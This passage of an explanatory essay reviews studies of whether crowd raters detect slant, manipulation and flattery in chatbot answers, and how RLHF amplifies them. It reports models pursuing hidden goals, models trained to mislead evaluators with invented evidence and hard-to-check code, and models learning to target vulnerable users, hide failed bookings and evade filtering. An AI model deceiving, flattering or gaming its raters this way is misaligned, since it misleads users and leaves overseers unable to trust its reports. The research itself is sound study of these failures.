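Nearly all the evidence that people recognise slant comes from American party politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), most participants also correctly perceived whether a chatbot that checked headlines leaned left or right. In party politics, raters already know what each side would say, so they can notice when something is missing. Few people know the two sides this well when they are landlords and tenants, or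 the maker of a sleeping tablet and its patients.

A single left-right scale doesn't cover every political dispute. Stray and colleagues found that their participants' views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal-conservative divide. A rater asked which party an answer favours might therefore miss a slant for or against unions.

But familiarity with a subject isn't enough for raters to recognise slant. Fisher's participants faced a choice between education and public safety, both familiar issues in American politics, and only about half of them called the biased model biased. They had no second model to compare it with, and nobody had asked them to look for slant. Westwood's participants had a second version and were asked to look for slant, so the difference between the studies is consistent with the idea that a second version helps, but it can't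 show how much. A direct test would give raters slanted answers on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and show half of the raters a fuller answer alongside.

Raters can recognise blatant slant without a second version to compare. Some of Stray's participants read only one answer and still complained that it was one-sided, more often when it had been written to argue a single side. These complaints came from people who gave the answer very low ratings, most of whom probably disagreed with it. Readers who agree with an answer have less reason to ask what is missing, and a second version could help them most.

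A second answer can help raters recognise slanted framing only if it contains what the first left out. In preference data, both answers often come from the same model or from models with similar training, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that nearly all models leaned the same way. If both answers about Somnel omit that people fell asleep only nine minutes sooner with it, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

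## Can crowd raters recognise manipulation and flattery?

A rater can recognise a slanted summary only if they know the facts its writer left out. Recognising manipulation also requires judging how a text affects its reader and, often, what its writer wanted. The rater may be the user whom the text influences, such as someone who talks with a chatbot and then votes on its answers, or an onlooker, such as a paid worker who reads the transcript afterwards. Users don't know what they would have decided without the conversation. Onlookers have no stake in the outcome, but they see only the words.

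### A hidden aim

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves people free to weigh them. The same sentence can be manipulation or rational persuasion, depending on why the writer chose it.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a language model's goal an outsider can infer from what it writes. They wrote 540 everyday decisions between two options and recorded which option each of 15 models recommended when it had no goal. They then told the model to promote the other option. This instruction was in the system prompt, where a company gives its chatbot instructions that customers don't see. In one case, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund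 or a $150 voucher. With no goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

Someone who saw only that last reply could call it bad advice, but couldn't be sure that the company had asked for it, because models also give bad advice unprompted. The nine open-source models in the study pushed the option they normally advised against in 13.9% of replies when they had no goal. The figure was 54.1% when they had one, and 26.2% when the instructions also told them to hide it and write like a neutral adviser. Suppose that half of all chatbots have a hidden goal of this kind. The chance that a push comes from one of them is then

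0.262 / (0.262 + 0.139) = 0.65

If only one chatbot in ten has a hidden goal, the chance that a push comes from a chatbot with such a goal falls to 17%, so a rater who inferred a hidden goal from every push would usually be wrong.

Raters might still recognise the aim of a push from its wording. Jiang and colleagues asked two annotators to judge whether each of 100 pushes came from a model with a goal. The annotators were right 64% and 80% of the time on the 50 pushes that involved no instruction to hide the goal, and 56% and 66% of the time on the 50 that did. Guessing would give about 50%. With 50 pushes in each set, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so on the second set the first annotator may have been guessing and the second did only a little better. Two annotators also can't represent all crowd raters.

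The hidden goals did leave traces in the replies. A program that Jiang and colleagues trained on replies with hidden goals ranked a random goal-driven push above a random spontaneous one 95.5% of the time. For a program trained only on replies from models that weren't told to hide the goal, the figure on hidden goals was 61.2%. It fell to 48.0%, no better than chance, when the models hid the goal by giving only plain facts. The traces therefore depend on how the model hides its goal, and a rater who has never seen the method used wouldn't know what to look for.

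Raters also need to see the user's message to tell whether a reply exploits something the user said. Jiang and colleagues took replies that pushed an option and reversed one sentence in the customer's message, so that "Money is extremely tight for me right now" became "Money is not an issue for me right now". For most of these replies, two LLM judges changed their verdict on whether the reply exploited the customer's situation, although the reply was the same. Many of the altered conversations sounded unnatural, so real cases are probably less ambiguous.

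### What users say about a manipulative assistant

Users see the whole conversation and have a strong interest in not being misled. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether this is enough to protect them. They randomly assigned 233 people to either financial or emotional decisions and to one of three assistants based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The financial decisions were about buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or clothes. The emotional ones were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

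Each scenario had four options. In the financial scenarios, one option met the buyer's needs and budget. The others were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one that looked cheap but required a subscription. In the emotional scenarios, one option was a constructive way of coping and the other three were harmful, such as blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

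The neutral assistant had instructions to act in the user's interest. The manipulative assistant had a hidden objective to steer the user towards one of the harmful options. A third assistant had the same objective and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. The first two columns of figures are shares of decisions, and the last two are shares of participants:

| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option | Called the assistant helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
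|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial: manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial: manipulative, with strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional: manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional: manipulative, with strategies | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for moves to a harmful option with the neutral financial assistant, but the gap is large with either figure. "Moved to a harmful option" includes people who switched from one harmful option to another.

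The manipulative assistant more than doubled harmful moves in the financial scenarios, yet 86.8% of its users called it helpful. Imagine a developer who has equal numbers of neutral and manipulative assistants and learns that a user found one of them helpful. The chance that it is manipulative is

0.868 / (0.868 + 0.975) = 0.47

The probability was 50% before the developer heard from the user, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the user's approval. The percentages correspond to about 33 of 38 people for the manipulative assistant and 39 of 40 for the neutral one. With groups this small, even the 11-point difference could be due to chance.

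These users weren't necessarily wrong to say "helpful". An assistant can explain four products clearly, answer every question and still recommend the wrong one. Sabour and colleagues also got these figures by sorting participants' written answers into "helpful" and "not helpful" themselves, rather than by using a rating scale. Nobody asked participants whether the assistant had a hidden motive, so some may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Asking directly would probably lead more participants to report suspicion, but it might also make more users of the neutral assistant suspicious.

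The two manipulative assistants did about equal harm in the financial scenarios, but users of the one with a list of strategies were about twice as likely to mention a hidden motive (about 11 people against 5). Users may notice manipulative tactics more readily than bad advice, but with so few people this is only a possibility. In the emotional scenarios, the assistant with strategies tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its responses and used guilt in only 5.1%, so a rater who looks for pressure and threats would miss most of the manipulation.

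The scenarios were hypothetical, and participants knew no money was at stake, so they may have been less careful than real buyers. Sabour and colleagues also tested only one model. According to Jiang and colleagues, a version of the work published in September 2026 found that a hidden objective multiplied the odds of choosing the inferior option by five to eight, and that participants still rated the assistants as helpful.

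### Tactics and effects

If users can't report manipulation reliably, a developer could ask other people to count the manipulative tactics in the transcript instead. The count would measure harm only if more tactics meant more influence. Akbulut and colleagues tested that link in nine experiments with 10,101 crowd workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

Participants rated their opinion on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but was not told to use such tactics, and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, including by committing money.

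The cards were also one-sided, so one-sidedness alone doesn't explain any difference between the groups, but a conversation differs from a set of cards in other ways.

Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it succeeded. An observer who counted the tactics perfectly could therefore still misjudge which conversations had the most influence. A change of opinion is not proof of manipulation either, because people also change their minds when given good reasons, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed opinions "persuasive efficacy".

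A developer has to decide whether a label should record manipulation itself or its effect on the person. Manipulation is a fault in the model even when it fails, and an onlooker may be able to see it. A developer can find out whether a conversation led someone to a worse decision only by comparing people who had the conversation with similar people who didn't.

### Does it help to tell users?

Users might judge better if they knew the assistant's aim. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose from a short list. The chatbot's hidden objective was to move them towards a harmful belief on that topic. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and these participants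 could click to see the relevant phrase, an explanation and the motive it might serve.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without these notices and 3.3 points with them. Participants also rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7 before they were told its true aim. Its average rating for having good intentions was 5.02 without notices and 3.51 with them. Ratings of how biased its advice was rose from 4.30 to 5.55.

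Even the participants without notices rated the chatbot's bias slightly above the middle of the scale, so some of them probably noticed that its advice was one-sided. On average, they still trusted its intentions. One participant in an earlier round of interviews, who had seen the tags, described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". A rater who feels this way might give a low score for balance and a high one for honesty.

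At the end, Smith and colleagues told both groups what the chatbot had been trying to do and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell further among participants who had seen no notices. Participants judged the same words differently because they now knew the chatbot's aim, which suggests that their first ratings depended partly on a guess about that aim.

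The experiment doesn't show that the notices made people better at recognising manipulation. Every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot, so general distrust would have produced the same results as better judgement. Smith and colleagues would have needed a third group, who saw similar notices while talking with an honest chatbot, to tell the two apart.

The notices also relied on information that no rater has, because the interface displayed the tactics the chatbot had planned before it wrote. Even with this help, participants questioned the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages and went along with it in 40.5%.

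Simpler warnings have been less effective. City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* describes a Princeton University trial in which 2,012 people chose a book from a catalogue where one in five titles was secretly sponsored. A persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book, to 61%. An explicit "sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5%. Participants also found the persuasive chatbots more satisfying than a plain search. Some people may have seen the label and reasonably ignored it, since a sponsored book can be a good choice.

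A warning also failed in experiments on biased writing assistants. The experiments were published in *Science Advances*, according to Dolan's (2026) *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that more than 2,500 people took part. Without their noticing, their opinions on subjects such as the death penalty moved towards the bias in the suggested text. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the change. Instructions telling raters to watch out for manipulation may therefore achieve little. Smith's notices pointed to a phrase and explained what it was doing, which may be why they worked better than a general warning or a label.

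### How far onlookers agree

People judging conversations they aren't part of escape most of the influence of any manipulation, but they often disagree about whether it is present. Annotators' agreement on manipulation had a kappa of 0.596 for the film dialogues in *MentalManip* (2024) and 0.429 for the reality television conversations among several people in *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025). If chance agreement was 50% in both cases, raw agreement was about 80% and 71%.

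The difference may come from the material. Scriptwriters usually want the audience to understand a character's goals, while reality show contestants have reasons to hide theirs, and a group conversation has more people to keep track of. But the two projects also had different annotators and instructions, which could explain some or all of the gap.

Chatbots' replies produce an even wider range:

| Study | What annotators judged | Kappa |
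|---|---|---|
| *MentalManip* | Manipulation in film dialogue | 0.596 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Manipulation in reality television | 0.429 |
| Smith and colleagues | Manipulative tactics and hidden motives in a chatbot's replies | 0.352 to 0.486 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether a reply steers the customer towards a particular option | 0.90 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether a reply uses the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take it | 0.69 |

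Smith's annotators were two of the paper's authors, who knew the list of tactics but agreed only moderately. Jiang's annotators did better with narrower questions. A rater can answer "Does the reply steer the customer towards the voucher?" by reading the reply, without deciding where persuasion becomes manipulation. But that question already specifies the voucher, and an ordinary rater wouldn't know which option to ask about.

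High agreement on the narrower questions also doesn't show whether a reply is manipulative. For example, "Since money is tight, the cheaper plan would suit you" uses the customer's situation as a reason, but it may be sincere and correct. Jiang and colleagues could suspect such appeals because they knew the model had recommended the other option when it had no goal.

Labels with poor agreement can still be informative on average. In another 2025 study, annotators compared a response that researchers had elicited to be manipulative with one that they hadn't. They picked the elicited response as more manipulative in 72% of ratings, but their agreement on individual items was no better than chance.

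These results look contradictory, but a simple case produces both. Suppose that every annotator has a 72% chance of picking the provoked response in every pair. Two annotators then give the same verdict with probability

0.72² + 0.28² = 0.518 + 0.078 = 0.60

Two annotators who each picked the provoked response 72% of the time, regardless of the pair, would also agree 60% of the time by chance, so kappa is zero. The average of many ratings can still be clear, as it was when thousands of people judged partisan slant.

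A developer could use such ratings to check whether a new model is more manipulative than an old one, but not to identify which of the new model's responses are manipulative. If provocation had worked in only some pairs and annotators could tell which, they would have agreed more often on those pairs, and kappa would have been above zero. A reward model trained on these labels could learn only what the provoked responses have in common, which might be a blunt tone that has little to do with manipulation.

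### Flattery and the user's approval

Raters can miss manipulation because its aim is hidden. Sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or good advice, doesn't need a hidden aim. Users can see the praise and may like it, so they can end up rating a response highly because it is sycophantic. Sycophancy can also serve someone else's aim. In Jiang's study, the models often used flattery to push the company's option when a customer admitted to knowing little about the subject.

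Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Science*) found that AI models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do in response to similar requests for personal advice. For example, if people approved of users' actions in 40% of cases, models would approve in about 60%. The human responses came from a crowd, which can judge a stranger too harshly after reading one paragraph of their side of the story. The gap therefore shows that models are more indulgent than people, but it does not by itself show how often the models are wrong.

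In one experiment, participants talked with a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the answers 9% higher than participants who received non-sycophantic answers.

Even a 9% difference can decide many comparisons. Suppose ordinary answers average 5 out of 7 and sycophantic ones 5.45, and individual ratings of each kind have a standard deviation of 1.2. If the ratings are roughly normal and independent, a randomly chosen sycophantic answer outscores a randomly chosen ordinary one about 60% of the time. Training on many such comparisons could push a model towards flattery even though no single rater strongly preferred it.

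The participants were judging advice about their own behaviour, where flattery should work best. Someone who asks how to fix a spreadsheet gains less from being told they are right, because the spreadsheet still won't work. The 9% is an average for conversations about personal behaviour, where nobody can look up, for example, who was right in a quarrel between friends. It may therefore overstate the problem for requests where users can quickly test the answer.

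The crowd's responses give some reason to think that onlookers are less easily pleased. The people who wrote them had no stake in the quarrel, and they approved of the user's actions less often than the models did. But writing a response differs from choosing between two, and an onlooker asked which answer "the user would find more helpful" might pick the flattering one because they expect the user to prefer it.

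### Warmth without flattery

One could reply that users are right to prefer some of these answers. Someone who describes a painful quarrel may need sympathy before they can think about what to do next, and an answer that offers it is better than one that goes straight to their mistakes. Encouragement can also help someone carry out a good plan. On this view, part of the 9% reflects correct judgements of quality, and training it away would make the model colder and less useful.

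This is a good objection to treating every high rating for a supportive answer as an error, but it doesn't apply to answers that support a false belief or a bad decision. An answer can include "I can see why that upset you" without including "You did nothing wrong", so a study can vary sympathy and approval separately.

Suppose a user writes that a friend is demanding £50 which the user has already repaid, and attaches a list of payments. In one version the list shows that the user is right, and in the other it shows that the £50 is still outstanding. Researchers write four answers by combining a warm or a plain tone with a verdict for or against the user. Each participant plays the part of the user, sees one version of the list and rates one answer. For the version in which the user is wrong, invented average ratings out of 7 might look like this:

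| | "You still owe £50" (correct) | "You've paid it all" (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tone | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Warm tone | 5.2 | 5.5 |

Warmth adds 0.6 points whether the answer is right or wrong. The answer that agrees with the user scores 0.3 points higher even though it is wrong, so these raters are rewarding flattery. A study that compared only the plain, correct answer with the warm, incorrect one would find a difference of 0.9 points but couldn't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of agreement.

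The version in which the user is right is a check on whether raters also respond to accuracy. There, the answer that agrees with the user is also correct, so it should score higher even with raters who care only about accuracy. If it scored 0.3 points higher in both versions, raters would be responding to agreement alone. If it scored 2 points higher when the user was right and 0.3 when the user was wrong, they would be responding to both, because accuracy raises the agreeing answer's score only when the user is right and lowers it otherwise. If the two effects add up, agreement is worth 1.15 points (the average of the two figures) and accuracy 0.85 (half the difference between them).

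The researchers could then show the same answers to onlookers and to people who play the part of the friend. If onlookers don't show the 0.3-point preference for the incorrect verdict, it came from having a stake in the dispute, and the developer could have people other than the user rate such answers. If onlookers show it too, they may not have read the list of payments, and asking a different group won't help.

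Warmth is harder to separate from manipulation than from a wrong verdict, because a sympathetic sentence can itself apply pressure. In Jiang's study, the best detection program missed more of the replies that exploited a customer's situation when the customer was anxious or short of money than when the customer was calm or well off. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting replies share most of their words with exploitative ones because both name the customer's situation. A rater scoring for warmth could give full marks to both "I know this is stressful, so take your time" and "I know this is stressful, so let's get it settled today".

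## What does training on these ratings do to a model?

Training can turn raters' modest preference for assertive or flattering answers into a strong habit, because it keeps favouring whatever scores highest.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

A developer can use a reward model without any training. The language model writes 16 answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. This method is called best-of-N. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 16 lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. For any other property that has a straight-line relationship with the score,

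average rise in the property = 1.77 × (its correlation with the score)

Hosking's raters gave assertiveness a correlation of 0.68 with overall scores. Suppose that accuracy correlates with them at 0.3 and willingness to admit uncertainty at −0.1. If the reward model's scores match the raters' scores, the chosen answers change as follows:

| Property | Correlation with the score | Average change, in standard deviations | Chosen answers that are above the model's average |
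|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 0.68 | +1.20 | 93% |
| Accuracy | 0.3 | +0.53 | 71% |
| Admitting uncertainty | −0.1 | −0.18 | 43% |

Training on these ratings improves accuracy, but it raises assertiveness more than twice as much, which makes a confident tone less useful as a cue to accuracy. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this. Stronger selection widens the difference. The best of two answers scores 0.56 standard deviations above average, which would raise assertiveness by 0.38 standard deviations. The best of 64 scores 2.34 above average, which would raise it by 1.59.

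The 0.68 may be too high for this purpose, because Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied the tone. Sixteen answers from one model to the same prompt would differ less in tone.

Training changes what a model writes, whereas best-of-N only picks from what it already writes. Training can teach a model that has no information about Somnel to sound sure about it, but not to be accurate. Hosking's tentative finding that Llama 2 sounded unusually assertive for its quality would fit this.

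### How training multiplies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on ratings makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They start from a known result about RLHF with a penalty for drift. If training succeeds perfectly, the new probability of each answer is

π = π₀ × exp(r / β) / Z

As before, π₀ is the original probability, r is the reward score and β is the strength of the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

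Suppose that a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, roughly the rate that a 9% higher rating for sycophantic answers could produce. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answers then score ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than the corrections. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41/β):

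| Penalty strength β | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

With the weakest penalty, the model almost always agrees with the user, even though raters chose the correction in four out of ten comparisons. A model that agreed in 1% of its answers before training would agree in 37% afterward. Training multiplies an existing tendency to agree, so a model that never agreed would not start. Consistent with this, Shapira and colleagues find that the effect vanishes when a model assigns such high probability to the facts that the user's opinion doesn't change its answer.

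Training may not make a model more sycophantic even if raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so clear that they prefer it to the agreeing answer 99% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons. However, the tenth correction scores 4.6 points above it and the other nine score only 0.41 below it, so corrections have the higher average score. Gentle training would then make the model agree less often. Similarly, strong training can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores.

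Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N selection) led to more agreement on those prompts as N grew, and less on the rest.

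The same procedure can reduce sycophancy or increase it, depending on which kind of answer the reward model scores higher. The experiment used existing reward models and collected no new human ratings. Every prompt contained a false belief, so the 30–40% figure doesn't apply to ordinary requests. Real training also stops short of the optimum in the formula.

### Approval without correctness

Shapira's experiment measured how reward models respond but did not test whether people are misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the answers a model gave before and after training, on tasks with known correct answers.

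The question-answering task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces), or nearly 4,000 words. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems, where a program counted as correct if it passed every one of the problem's tests, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs, and first trained each to imitate good examples. They then applied RLHF with three reward signals:

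- For questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers with arguments, which an earlier study had collected without a time limit.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, the website now called LMArena.
- For programs, a simulated reward gave 1 point to any program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to the rest.

The simulated reward imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63). The correlation between their verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49.

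The evaluators were better qualified than most crowd raters. Thirty-five native English speakers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues dismissed careless applicants after a trial and paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

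| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

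Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so a developer who relied on approval would have reported progress where there was almost none. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance, so the arguments were misleading them.

Evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after RLHF, so the averages weren't produced by a few gullible people.

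Training made the model's outputs harder to check. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, picked quotations that seemed to support its answer, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its wrong programs had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests.

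Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on true correctness. Correctness improved, and the approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The time limits probably mattered a great deal, because nobody can read nearly 4,000 words carefully in three minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more time would have protected the evaluators. But three minutes is more than Hosking's raters typically spent on a pair of answers.

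These models had seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so the results are harder to apply to current models. A stronger model can answer more of the questions correctly, so it can get high ratings more often through accuracy and less often through bluffing. Its remaining errors may also be harder to spot, as Subbiah and colleagues found with newer models' summaries.

### What the model and its reward could see

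A more serious objection concerns the training itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on Wen's experiments and found in the code that the reward models for the question-answering task received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

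The model in training also had too little information. The code cut its passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered with certainty, according to a check with GPT-4o. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly for a guess. In the critics' reruns of the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

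Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward and the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again removed the text that had been missing before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from using the full passages.

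This is strong evidence that Wen's results aren't typical of RLHF. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the restrictions were deliberate, because people with limited time can't check long sources either. But their paper doesn't mention that the reward models weren't given the passage, which readers need to know to judge how realistic the experiment was.

The criticism also has limits. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. The retrained model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody knows whether its arguments for those answers would have misled evaluators more than before. On programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code, but they didn't test whether this explained the results.

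Wen's experiments are most informative about cases where whoever supplies the reward can't check the answer. A crowd rater who has never heard of Somnel and doesn't look up the trial is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage. The evaluators' errors show that arguments such a judge rates highly can also mislead people who have the source but little time to read it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that Wen's experiment shows how strong this incentive is in ordinary practice.

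*Machine Bullshit* (2025) included a benchmark of political neutrality, so it tested slanted framing, which the question-answering and programming tasks don't. After RLHF, the share of answers that evaluators gave the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On the neutrality benchmark, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%.

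### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

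OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

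A small shift in weight towards users' ratings can make a flattering answer score higher overall than a frank one. Suppose the flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower on the main signal and 1 point higher on users' ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall (−0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2). If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher. Shapira's analysis implies that training would then push the model towards flattery instead of away from it.

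The tests before release gave conflicting results. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

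The user trials were poorly suited to catching the problem because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and also do better in a test that uses those ratings. The trials also included side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but users' liking for flattery could affect these too.

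The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

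This is the clearest case of real users' ratings favouring a model that its developer then judged harmful. But OpenAI published no figures, called its explanation an early assessment, and had changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the new ratings contributed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on people's ratings of answers to their own questions produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent raters, but they haven't tested this.

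### Models that single out vulnerable users

Training on users' ratings could lead to worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four situations, with other language models playing all the users and giving the ratings. Carroll was also one of Wen's critics, so that criticism came from someone who takes the danger seriously.

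The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. It learned a different harmful behaviour in each situation:

- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs, it learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from making the trip.
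- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared after only a few rounds of training. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Williams and colleagues first trained a model with simulated users who could all be won over by harmful answers. Then, in the conversations about harmful habits, they made only some users susceptible. Even when just 2% of users rewarded encouragement of their habits, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sound advice.

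For example, suppose sound advice scores 0 with everyone, while encouragement scores +1 with the vulnerable 2% of users and −1 with the rest. Encouraging everyone would average −0.96 (0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1), so a model that treated all users alike would score highest by giving sound advice. A model that can tell users apart could average +0.02 by encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving the rest sound advice. In the study, the model recognised vulnerable users from background descriptions of their character, and the result held even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

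Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of individual errors on a crowd's judgment of a headline, but it doesn't prevent this kind of targeting. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that raters become easier to target when they hold the conversations themselves and reveal something about who they are.

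Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what a model learns from such users but doesn't measure how many real people resemble them. They considered a trial with real users too costly and ethically difficult, and cited Wen's human study to support their conclusions. The later criticism of that study weakens this support.

Standard tests often failed to detect the damage from this training. The models' scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were often no worse than before, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful habits, even when such data made up 75% of the total.

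Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove training conversations in which it judged the model's behaviour harmful. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but not reliably. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead more often tried to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to recognise as deception.

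## Do expert raters, more raters or AI judges do better?

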